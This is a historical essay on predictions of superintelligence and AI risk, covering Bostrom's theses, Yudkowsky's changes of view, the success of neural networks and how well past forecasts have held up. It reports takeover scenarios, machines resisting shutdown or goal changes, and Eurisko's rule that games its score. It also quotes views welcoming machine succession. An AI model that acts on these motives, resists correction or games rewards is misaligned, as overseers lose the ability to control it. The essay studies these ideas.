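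Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the worry to a wider public. In 1998 Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls being troubled most by a passage in which people let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions are better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning, which resembles Butler's argument from dependence and does not assume that machines are hostile.

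Joy then found support for it in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec wrote that when the Panama isthmus rose and joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, though he thought the taxes he proposed on robot companies might delay this, "perhaps for a long while". Joy expected computers a million times more powerful by 2030, and robots that could make improved copies of themselves soon afterwards. He thought "the robots would in no sense be our children".

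Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable and had found that people tend to "overestimate our design abilities". Moravec, by contrast, was confident that engineers could choose every nuance of a robot's motives. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. He took his fears to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis may well have been right, but he did not answer Kaczynski's passage, in which people lose control because each step is small and welcome.

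### Yudkowsky changes sides

Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. In the late 1990s, they disagreed about whether a superintelligence would be good without anyone making it so. Yudkowsky, a self-taught 17-year-old American, thought it would. In *Sites* (1996), a message to a transhumanist mailing list, he announced an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

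He later explained why. As Yudkowsky recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so it seemed obvious that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the more elaborate argument that he was making by 1997. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *D* the amount by which building a superintelligence would then be better than not building one. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected gain from building is therefore

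*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*,

and as long as *p* is above zero, only the sign of *D* matters. He took *D* to be positive because people had failed for millennia to discover the meaning of life and a superintelligence might succeed. Anyone who warned that it would wipe out humanity was saying either that this was the right thing to do, or that nothing was right, in which case there was nothing wrong with building it.

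The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that *D* is positive. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky identifies the flaw as treating "right" and "compelling to any possible mind" as the same thing. A historian can understand a code of honour thoroughly and feel no urge to fight a duel, and a machine could likewise understand morality without feeling any urge to act on it.

Bostrom had already made this objection to Yudkowsky in December 1998. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but questioned whether it would act accordingly. He wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and wanted a machine that would look for correct moral answers by itself. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and described a machine with a slightly wrong definition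 that kept someone alive for trillions of years and was forbidden even to relieve their boredom. The example warns of a machine that takes its goal literally, but Yudkowsky used it to argue against giving the machine human goals at all. He put the chance that built-in restraints would work at about 1 percent.

Yudkowsky expressed more doubt in the same message than in his later account. He wrote that if superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way to find out except by trying. He was in a hurry because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would destroy humanity first.

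Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out how to win that race. Programmers would write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because no part of the brain specialises in computer code. An AI could have a built-in sense for code, which he called its "ancestral savannah". He expected the work to require a huge amount of brilliant hand-written design, and denied that simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

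He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at a war game and at circuit design. Eurisko worked by rules of thumb and could write new ones, including rules for making rules. Lenat reported in 1983 that one of the new rules quickly earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the credits whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Lenat could find the trick because he could read the rule, and he stopped such tricks by putting some of the code where Eurisko could not change it.

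Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a seed AI. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he was designing goal systems to make such a machine benevolent, much closer to what Bostrom had asked for. His change of mind took several more steps, and Yudkowsky and Ruby date the last of them to 2003 in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. By his own account, he came to see intelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes it ranks highest. Natural selection had designed eyes and wings in a similar way, without any morality. Yudkowsky tells the story as a lesson in the dangers of careless thinking and warns that his memory has needed correcting, but his messages from the time confirm the main outline.

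Yudkowsky then decided that nobody, including him, knew enough to build the machine safely, and that he had to stop and say so. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that anyone who tried to solve safety before having a concrete design would probably miss something important and would not finish first. Yudkowsky answered that engineers cannot add safety to a finished AI, because what the machine tries to do is the whole design. Another commenter added that there is no point in being first to a disaster. Both sides had a case. Legg was right that safety work depends on what kind of machine people build, and Yudkowsky's institute was preparing for one that its staff would write themselves. But working more slowly than a reckless rival does not make the rival's machine safer.

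Yudkowsky's reversal also raises the question of how far to trust him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges that he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else, but describes dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions from every stage of his career. This record is a good reason to discount his probabilities and dates, but it matters less for his arguments, which readers can check for themselves.

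### Bostrom's two theses

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gave the most careful account of the danger, and its argument rests on two theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine far cleverer than any person might have no final goal except to calculate more digits of pi.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The pi machine would stop producing digits if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would let it calculate more digits. A machine that made paperclips would have the same reasons, and so would most others. Yudkowsky's short version, quoted by Caplan (2016),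 is that a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it could use.

Caplan, who is skeptical of such predictions, agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice" but found Yudkowsky's other formulations of orthogonality too full of jargon to judge. Few critics need to deny the thesis, because it is only the claim that a clever machine with a terrible goal is possible. They can still point out that people do not pick a machine's goals at random. Bostrom replied that a simple, meaningless goal is easier to code than human values, and easier for an AI to learn, so a team in a hurry would tend to choose one. His point about coding applies only if programmers write the goal.

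A critic of instrumental convergence could say that endless power is useful only for open-ended goals. A machine that wants exactly a million paperclips could make them and stop. Bostrom answered that it could never be certain it had counted correctly, so it might go on acquiring resources in order to check. This strange behaviour follows only if the machine cares about every tiny increase in the probability that it has met its goal, and about nothing else. In 2008 one of Yudkowsky's readers had made the more general objection that not everything worth calling a mind is an optimiser. People pursue goals, but they also get tired, lose interest and decide that something is good enough. Whether machines will be more single-minded depends on how people make them.

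### What readable code added to the danger

Unlike Good's neural net, the seed AI could read and edit its own code, and its goal was written in that code. These features encouraged people to expect a sudden jump in ability, a single winner, and a machine that would take its goal literally.

Bostrom expressed the speed of the jump as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further.

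Effort here means skilled design work, whether people or the machine do it. Once the machine does most of that work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence then grows exponentially, and if the difficulty falls, growth is even faster. A program that can read its own code might be able to improve itself greatly by changing a few lines, which would keep the difficulty low. A neural network gains little from reading its own weights, and if it wrote a better training program, someone would still have to run that program.

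Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contrasted his view of self-improvement with Yudkowsky's. The Longterm Wiki quotes him as expecting it to look like "AI systems doing R&D in the same way that humans do", whereas Yudkowsky expected extremely fast self-improvement before AI was superhuman at much else. Christiano's view still allows for an intelligence explosion, because AI could speed up research a great deal, but it suggests that progress would be visible in many fields first.

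The prediction of a single winner follows from the prediction of a sudden jump. If one project goes from human level to superintelligence in a few days, its nearest rival is unlikely to be only days behind, and by the time the rival catches up the winner may control everything. If the same change takes ten years, many projects will go through it together. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, argued about whether one team could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that dominates the others. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations that spread and are traded, so no team gets far ahead for long. Yudkowsky's case is strongest if intelligence depends on a few deep insights that fit in one team's code. If it depends on huge amounts of data and hardware, a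 small team has little chance, although a very large company might still pull ahead.

The fear that a machine will pursue its goals too literally comes most naturally from hand-written programs, since a computer follows its code even when the programmer meant something else. But the fear applies to learned goals as well. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. According to *Magical Categories*, Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build in reliable recognition of human expressions.

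Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecule from a smile, but argued that this would not make it care about the difference. Many rules fit the same training photographs, and "human smile" and "smile-shaped object" might fit them equally well. The two rules would lead to different behavior only when the machine became powerful enough to make things that were not in the photographs. Hibbard later revised the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This would help while people can object. A later section looks at the evidence on how training affects a machine's motives.

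So Bostrom's two theses, Vinge's point about competition and Kaczynski's point about dependence do not depend on readable code. But the scenario in which a small team suddenly overtakes everyone does, or at least on something equally easy to improve. By 2025 even Yudkowsky was describing AI as something people grow rather than build.

Readable code would also remove one obstacle to an intelligence explosion. By Bostrom's reasoning, a machine has reason to make its successors share its goal. A seed AI could copy that goal into the next version line by line and perhaps prove that nothing had changed. A neural network that trained a more capable network could not be sure what goal the new one would have. It would face the same problem as its human makers and might have the same reason to hold back. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because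 it does not want to lose its job. He thought the machine could avoid this by improving itself gradually with new equipment. But further training might change a network's goal along with its abilities.

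## How the success of neural networks changed forecasters' minds

Around 2000, Moravec, Hanson and Yudkowsky each expected a different kind of human-level machine, and none expected a large neural network trained on human writing. By the early 2020s such networks were the most capable AI systems. Several well-known forecasters then changed their minds. Their earlier statements show which parts of their predictions had depended on the kind of machine they had imagined.

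### An unfashionable method

Researchers had good reasons to doubt neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of what simple networks cannot do. The standard example is "exclusive or", which means outputting yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit outputs yes when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold *t*. It must output no when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be below zero. It must output yes for each input alone, so each weight must be greater than *t*. But then the sum of the two weights is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

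An extra layer solves this, because a middle unit can detect when both inputs are on and stop the network from answering yes. Training the middle layer was harder, because a label gives the correct final answer but not what the middle units should have done. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which traces the error back layer by layer, could train those units to detect useful features.

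Computers were also too slow. In *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, a former Berkeley student recalls that Hinton gave a talk there in about 1981, and that the graduate students immediately built their own network. It learned exclusive or, but when they ran it on a real problem for two days, it made no progress. Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, remembers Hinton as an obscure scientist whose approach was outside the mainstream. Hinton says in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most AI researchers "thought it was nonsense". They believed a network starting from random weights could never learn anything complicated unless someone first built a lot of structure into it.

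The first result that most of the field could not ignore came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs from 1,000 categories. They had trained it in less than a week on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which relied on features that people had designed. Backpropagation was by then 26 years old. The team had some new techniques, but the Berkeley student thinks the biggest change since 1981 was probably computing power.

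Go was expected to be much harder for machines than chess, because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that suggested promising moves and judged positions. The networks were trained first on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. *How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?* (2018) describes a stone AlphaGo placed on the fifth line from the edge, where players normally use the third or fourth. Lee was so shocked that he left the room, and the move later proved decisive. The following year, a version that learned without any human games beat the earlier program 100–0.

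OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and had learned to predict the next fragment of a word in a huge collection of text. People could give it a new task by typing a few examples. After seeing a few sums, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion weights got about half right. Nobody had programmed either version with rules for addition. ChatGPT brought a descendant of GPT-3 to the public in November 2022.

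### Moravec's argument returns

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to develop reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), thought this history fitted a pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that make use of computation eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers build in what they know because it helps within the few years of a project, and they work "as if the computation available to the agent were constant". Over a longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper, the built-in knowledge stops producing gains, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake it. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. Search succeeded in chess, learning in speech and image recognition, and the two together in Go.

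Moravec had said much the same to McCarthy in the 1970s. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026) recounts that Moravec compared intelligence to flight and thought almost anything would fly with enough power. But he accepted only half of what became Sutton's lesson, since he kept designing robots module by module.

Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people had only shifted their ingenuity to other parts of the work. The 2012 network applied the same small sets of weights to every part of a picture, so it didn't have to learn separately what a cup looks like in each corner. Brooks was right that a person had chosen that design, but it helps with every kind of object, whereas a rule about handles helps only with cups. Sutton's argument is stronger as advice about which knowledge to build in than as a claim that none is needed.

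The essayist Gwern Branwen went further in the week GPT-3 appeared. *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) set out the idea that intelligence needs only simple units, a simple training method, varied data and enormous scale. If this is right, researchers do not need to discover a theory of intelligence, and bigger networks will keep gaining abilities that smaller ones lack.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published measurements that January which supported part of this. They found that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as they spent more computation on training, in proportion to

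computation^−0.05.

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the error takes a million times as much. Laboratories could use the curve to estimate roughly how much better at prediction a bigger network would be, but not what new abilities it would have, and the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic came as a surprise. Branwen had to assume that small improvements in prediction would keep producing new abilities. The usual argument for this is that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Anyone can guess that "of" follows "a cup", but naming the murderer at the end of a detective story requires following the plot.

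*The Scaling Hypothesis* also cites Moravec's curves as an indication that computation would become cheap enough for insect-level networks in the 2010s. In a later comment, quoted under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Branwen wrote that the rise of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted the theory of Moravec and a few others. He added, "Even the dates are more or less correct!" Huxiu reports that Branwen himself once thought this kind of reasoning smacked of numerology.

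This gives Moravec too much credit. He predicted the price of computation, but he rejected the method that turned it into intelligence. He also priced the wrong thing, or at least only one of the two things that cost money. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, which Branwen prepared in 2026 with help from an AI model, points out that Moravec mostly estimated the cost of running a mind, whereas modern developers spend enormous amounts on training one. GPT-3 needs about two operations per weight for each word fragment. A computer that met Moravec's 1988 target of 10¹³ operations a second could, if it had enough memory, produce

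10¹³ ÷ (2 × 175 × 10⁹) ≈ 29 fragments a second,

which is faster than most people read. But training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and the same computer would need

3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or nearly 1,000 years.

So someone had to pay for thousands of processors at once, because a cheap computer on every desk would not have been enough. Moravec had hoped for such spending in 1974 but later stopped expecting it. This also changes who makes the successors. Moravec expected his robots to develop from cleaning machines sold to consumers, whereas the networks came from a few companies that could afford to train them.

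### Moravec and the office down the corridor

Moravec stopped giving talks and interviews a few years after *Robot* appeared. In April 2026, when he was 77 and seriously ill, he agreed to see Dan Kagan-Kans, and New York magazine published Kagan-Kans's profile of him that July. Huxiu and Infobae retell the profile at length.

Hinton and Moravec worked on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec thought Hinton's neural networks were a dead end because they imitated the look of a brain that nobody understood. According to Huxiu, he compared them to a cargo cult, whose followers build a control tower out of bamboo and wait for aeroplanes to land. Moravec's critics might have said the same of his own plan to reach intelligence by adding computing power without a theory. The comparison fails for networks because, unlike a bamboo tower, a network is corrected during training.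 Its weights change every time it gives a wrong answer, so it can arrive at a structure that works even if it started as a poor imitation of a brain. Wright makes a related point to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*: the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had assumed that people would first describe human thought precisely and then put it into a machine, but nobody turned out to need the description.

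ChatGPT changed Moravec's mind about neural networks. He told Kagan-Kans how surprised he was that Hinton's ideas had produced something that could pass Turing's test. Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people still dispute whether it has passed. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character. The judges took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is short, but Moravec's surprise does not depend on how strict the test is, because in the 1980s he had not expected networks to hold a conversation at all.

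He now thinks that AI is roughly on the schedule he set out and that people will not be able to control it. He had expected engineers to allow or forbid particular behaviour through hand-written modules, but neural networks have no such modules. He told Kagan-Kans that the way networks already get round restrictions suggests that restrictions won't work very well. He expects the machines to go their own way and people to make room for them.

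Without written motives, there is no reason to count on robot companies to pay for the long, comfortable retirement he had originally predicted for humanity. He still expects machines to replace people in the end, as he always had, which may be why he sounds so calm. When Weizenbaum made his accusation in a debate, he recalled thinking that no species lasts for ever. He has lost interest in uploading himself because it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

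His remark about restrictions is an impression. He calls himself a spectator and has published no argument for it. The remark is much better evidence about his own forecast than about restrictions, because he was giving up the assumption that had made the forecast comforting.

### Hinton and copies that learn together

Hinton had believed in neural networks for half a century, so their success alone cannot explain why he came to fear them. For most of that time he thought they would improve by becoming more like brains, and that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the danger, and shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

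Hinton changed his mind partly because of his work on saving electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and in 2022 he was looking for ways to run neural networks on analogue chips, which would use far less power than digital ones. No two analogue chips behave exactly alike, so each would have to learn to use its own quirks. What it learned would be useless to any other chip and would be lost when the chip broke. Thinking about these drawbacks made him see how valuable it was that digital networks could be copied from one machine to another. He was also impressed that year that Google's language model PaLM could explain why jokes were funny.

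The unit from the first section that learned to recognise cups shows how copies can share what they learn. It started with a weight of 0.2 for the curve and 0.4 for the handle, and the first photograph, with inputs of 1 and 0.5, called for changes of +0.3 and +0.15. Suppose an identical copy is looking at a different cup at the same moment, one with a blurred side and a clear handle, which gives inputs of 0.5 and 1. It scores this cup 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, so it falls short by 0.5, and the training rule calls for changes of

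curve weight: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.125

handle weight: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.25

The two copies exchange these figures and both apply the average, +0.2125 and +0.2, which brings their weights to 0.4125 and 0.6. Each copy now gives the first cup 0.71 instead of 0.4 and the second cup 0.81 instead of 0.5, although it has processed only one of them. Ten thousand copies can do the same with ten thousand different photographs. Engineers routinely train large networks this way because no single processor could process all the data.

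People cannot average their brains. The strength of a connection in one person's head is useful only alongside that person's other neurons, and nobody else has the same ones. Instead, a teacher produces sentences and a pupil's brain gradually changes until the pupil could have produced them too. Hinton puts the information in a sentence at about 100 bits. A network with a trillion weights can pass on something like a trillion bits each time its copies share what they have learned, which is as much as

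10¹² ÷ 100 = 10¹⁰ sentences.

Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need nearly 1,600 years to say ten billion sentences. Hinton's copies of a neural network can share that much information without talking. In 1951 Turing had supposed that machines would sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because it measures how much information the copies send, not how much of it is useful. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues found that copies in training could leave out 99.9 percent of the changes they exchanged without losing accuracy. That makes Hinton's ratio much smaller, though the remaining changes still contain as many bits as millions of sentences. A good sentence can also be more useful than its 100 bits suggest. A driver who is told "the bridge is out", for example, may not have to find out by experience. Most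 of the sharing also happens during training, so a chatbot talking to a million people does not normally learn from those conversations unless the company later trains it on them.

Hinton also pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models of 2023 had perhaps a hundredth as many and yet stored far more facts than any person. He suspected that backpropagation was better at storing knowledge in connections than whatever method the brain uses. But the models were trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that many words, so the comparison doesn't show that the models learn more from each page.

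Hinton's argument supports a claim about machines' abilities, but it does not explain why they would want to take over. Machines that can pool their experience, and that survive as long as somebody keeps the file, have advantages that people cannot get from schooling. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton expects the new beings to be much smarter than humans, and soon. Hinton objects to claims that he predicts extinction. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he calls it a serious possibility and compares the risk to a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, which nobody would board.

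### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, became famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self could arise from patterns that refer to themselves. He always thought machine minds were possible, but he thought they would have to be as rich as human ones. In the book, he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. But in 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

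In April 2000 Hofstadter hosted a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", prompted by new books by Moravec and Kurzweil. The speakers included both men and Joy. Hofstadter found Moravec's and Kurzweil's scenarios shocking and surreal, but he did not consider either man a crackpot and was dismayed that so few of his colleagues were discussing the scenarios. He thought human-level machines were too far off to worry about.

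Hofstadter still thought so in June 2022, when he wrote in The Economist that he and a friend had tested GPT-3 with absurd questions. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the program had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later he told an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing. He now expected machines to leave humanity far behind before long and become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He said that this depressed him and that he thought about it every day.

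Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind after computers succeeded at chess, then Go and much of translation, and then, with GPT-4, conversation. The design of language models upset him most, because his theory of the mind depended on loops, and these networks work out each word by passing signals in one direction only. If such a simple design could do so much, he thought, perhaps human minds were less deep than he had believed. That conclusion may be too quick, because a language model reads the words it has already produced before choosing the next one. The whole system therefore does have a loop, though a very different one from those he had written about.

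Hofstadter offered no new date and no account of how machines would take control, so his change of mind adds little to the case that they will. It is more useful as a test of his earlier reasoning. He had expected abilities such as translation and writing verse to arrive together with understanding, and he was confident about the future because understanding seemed far away. In July 2023 he wrote in The Atlantic that a GPT-4 imitation of his own writing was hollow and nothing like him. He could believe this and still expect machines to outdo people because he had stopped assuming that they would need real understanding first.

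### Yudkowsky and the method he dismissed

In his December 2008 post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalls a man asking whether he used neural networks in his work on AI. Yudkowsky said he certainly did not. The man protested that they were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody had any idea how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how a network solves a problem cannot be what makes it work. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether people need to know how an AI works in order to build one. He thought they did, so he expected a small group with deep insights to write the first seed AI.

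His warnings from the same period depended less on that plan. In a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, he told the story of army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. The network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may not be true, but it illustrates the same point as his argument with Hibbard about smiles. He thought networks were both a bad way to build a powerful machine and a dangerous one.

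AlphaGo Zero made Yudkowsky change the first of these opinions. In October 2017 he pointed out that a fairly simple program, given only the rules, had surpassed thousands of years of human Go knowledge in days. He took this as evidence against Hanson's view that progress would come from many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson replied that one board game is weak evidence about minds that need many different skills. Both had a point, and the result also counted against Yudkowsky's own expectation that progress would depend on deep insight written into the code. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 was smarter than he had thought this technology would get.

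In "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, much as a farmer knows how to raise a crop, but cannot say what the billions of resulting numbers mean. Yudkowsky's conclusion is even bleaker than before, because nobody can type a goal system like the one he designed in 2001 into a trained network. He and Soares now want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

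He predicted disaster from readable programs and then from unreadable ones, so a reader could fairly ask what evidence would have made him less worried. His best answer is that most of the danger never came from readable code, as the smile and tank examples suggest. But he had been wrong for years about which methods would work, which should lower anyone's confidence in his forecasts of what a trained network will do next.

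### The vacuum cleaner and the chatbot

Forecasters who thought human-level machines would require new insights into the mind revised their dates the most. Hinton and Hofstadter had thought such machines were distant because so much about the mind remained unexplained, but neural networks progressed without those explanations. Moravec had based his date on the price of computation, so he had little to revise.

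Forecasters changed the order in which they expected machines to gain abilities. Moravec had expected household chores first and reasoning last, around 2040. Huxiu reports that his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to meet the hopes he had for such machines in the 1980s, while he already discusses nuclear power and starship design with ChatGPT on his tablet. Neural networks most easily learn skills for which there are many examples, regardless of how long those skills took to evolve. The internet holds trillions of words but hardly any record of what a hand feels as it picks up a cup.

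The success of neural networks changed Moravec's and Yudkowsky's views on control, because each had relied on programmers writing the machine's motives. Hinton had never relied on that, and he already knew that a network's weights were hard to read. He grew more worried because he raised his estimate of what networks could do.

Opinions about whether succession would be good hardly changed. In 1987 Moravec looked forward to "something transcending everything we know", as quoted by Webb Wright, and he is still at peace with the idea. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton, whose essay revived the case for computation, as saying that "we should not resist succession". Yudkowsky agrees with both that machines could end up in charge, but he has been trying to prevent it for more than twenty years. Not everyone who saw the same results became alarmed. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing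 Award with Hinton for their work on neural networks, and in 2023, a few weeks after Hinton left Google, he called the fear that AI would take over the world ridiculous.

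## Whether the predicted dates have held up

Moravec thinks AI is roughly on the schedule he set out, but he gave separate dates for cheap computers as powerful as a brain, robots as capable as people, and an economy that machines run without human help. A forecaster can be right about the price of computers and wrong about what people will do with them, so the table lists the three kinds of prediction separately.

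| Kind | Forecast | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations a second from a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Hardware | Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ from a $1,000 computer | 2030 | Met in 2017 |
| Hardware | Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ from a home computer, at about $1,000 | Before 2030 | Met between 2018 and 2025, depending on the type of operation |
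| Hardware | Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2019 | Missed by a factor of nearly 200 |
| Human-level AI | Turing, 1950: after five minutes of typed questions, an average judge picks out the machine no more than 70 percent of the time | About 2000 | Met, roughly 25 years late |
| Human-level AI | Simon, 1960, repeated in 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980, then 1985 | Failed |
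| Human-level AI | Good, 1962: a machine that can design better machines | 1978 | Failed |
| Human-level AI | Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Failed |
| Human-level AI | Minsky, 1970 (disputed): the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Failed, if he said it |
| Human-level AI | Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
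| Human-level AI | Kurzweil, 1999: machines reach human level | 2029 | Open |
| Human-level AI | Moravec, 1999: a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Open, with robots behind his timetable |
| Succession | Moravec, 1995: robots do every job, and some companies have no human staff or investors | About 2040 | Open |
| Succession, by merger | Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

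Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original passage behind Simon's line, which people often quote to show that AI forecasts are worthless. He found that Simon expected people to keep a good deal of the work. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, people would go on doing the tasks where machines beat them by the narrowest margin. Simon thought these would include manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, but his list of surviving jobs has proved much more accurate than his date.

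The 1970 Minsky quotation is poor evidence of what he believed. It comes from an article about the robot Shakey that Brad Darrach wrote for Life magazine. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, complained that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office when nobody had demonstrated anything to him. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky made a nearly as bold prediction under his own name in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm."

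In 1970, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than he had predicted in 1962.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they judged more than half plainly false. His 2029 date for human-level AI has held up better than most of those predictions. It looked extreme in 1999, but several current forecasts fall within a few years of it.

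### What $1,000 bought

The supercomputer Moravec had predicted came first. By his account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about six million dollars and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. This was about six years earlier and four million dollars cheaper than he had predicted.

The $1,000 forecasts are harder to check because Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, while makers of graphics cards, which now do most AI computing, quote floating-point operations. These are additions and multiplications of numbers such as 0.4125, and a chip does more of them each second if it stores the numbers less precisely.

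*Introducing The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, The World's Fastest Gaming GPU* (Burnes, 2017) announced an NVIDIA graphics card priced at $699. *Nvidia's Turing Architecture Explored* (Tom's Hardware) gives the card's speed as 11.3 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, the usual standard for graphics. Moravec's threshold of 10¹³ operations a second was therefore reached in 2017, thirteen years early, with about $300 of his $1,000 budget left for the rest of a basic computer. His prediction was even more cautious than that suggests, because $1,000 in 1988 was worth about twice as much as in 2017.

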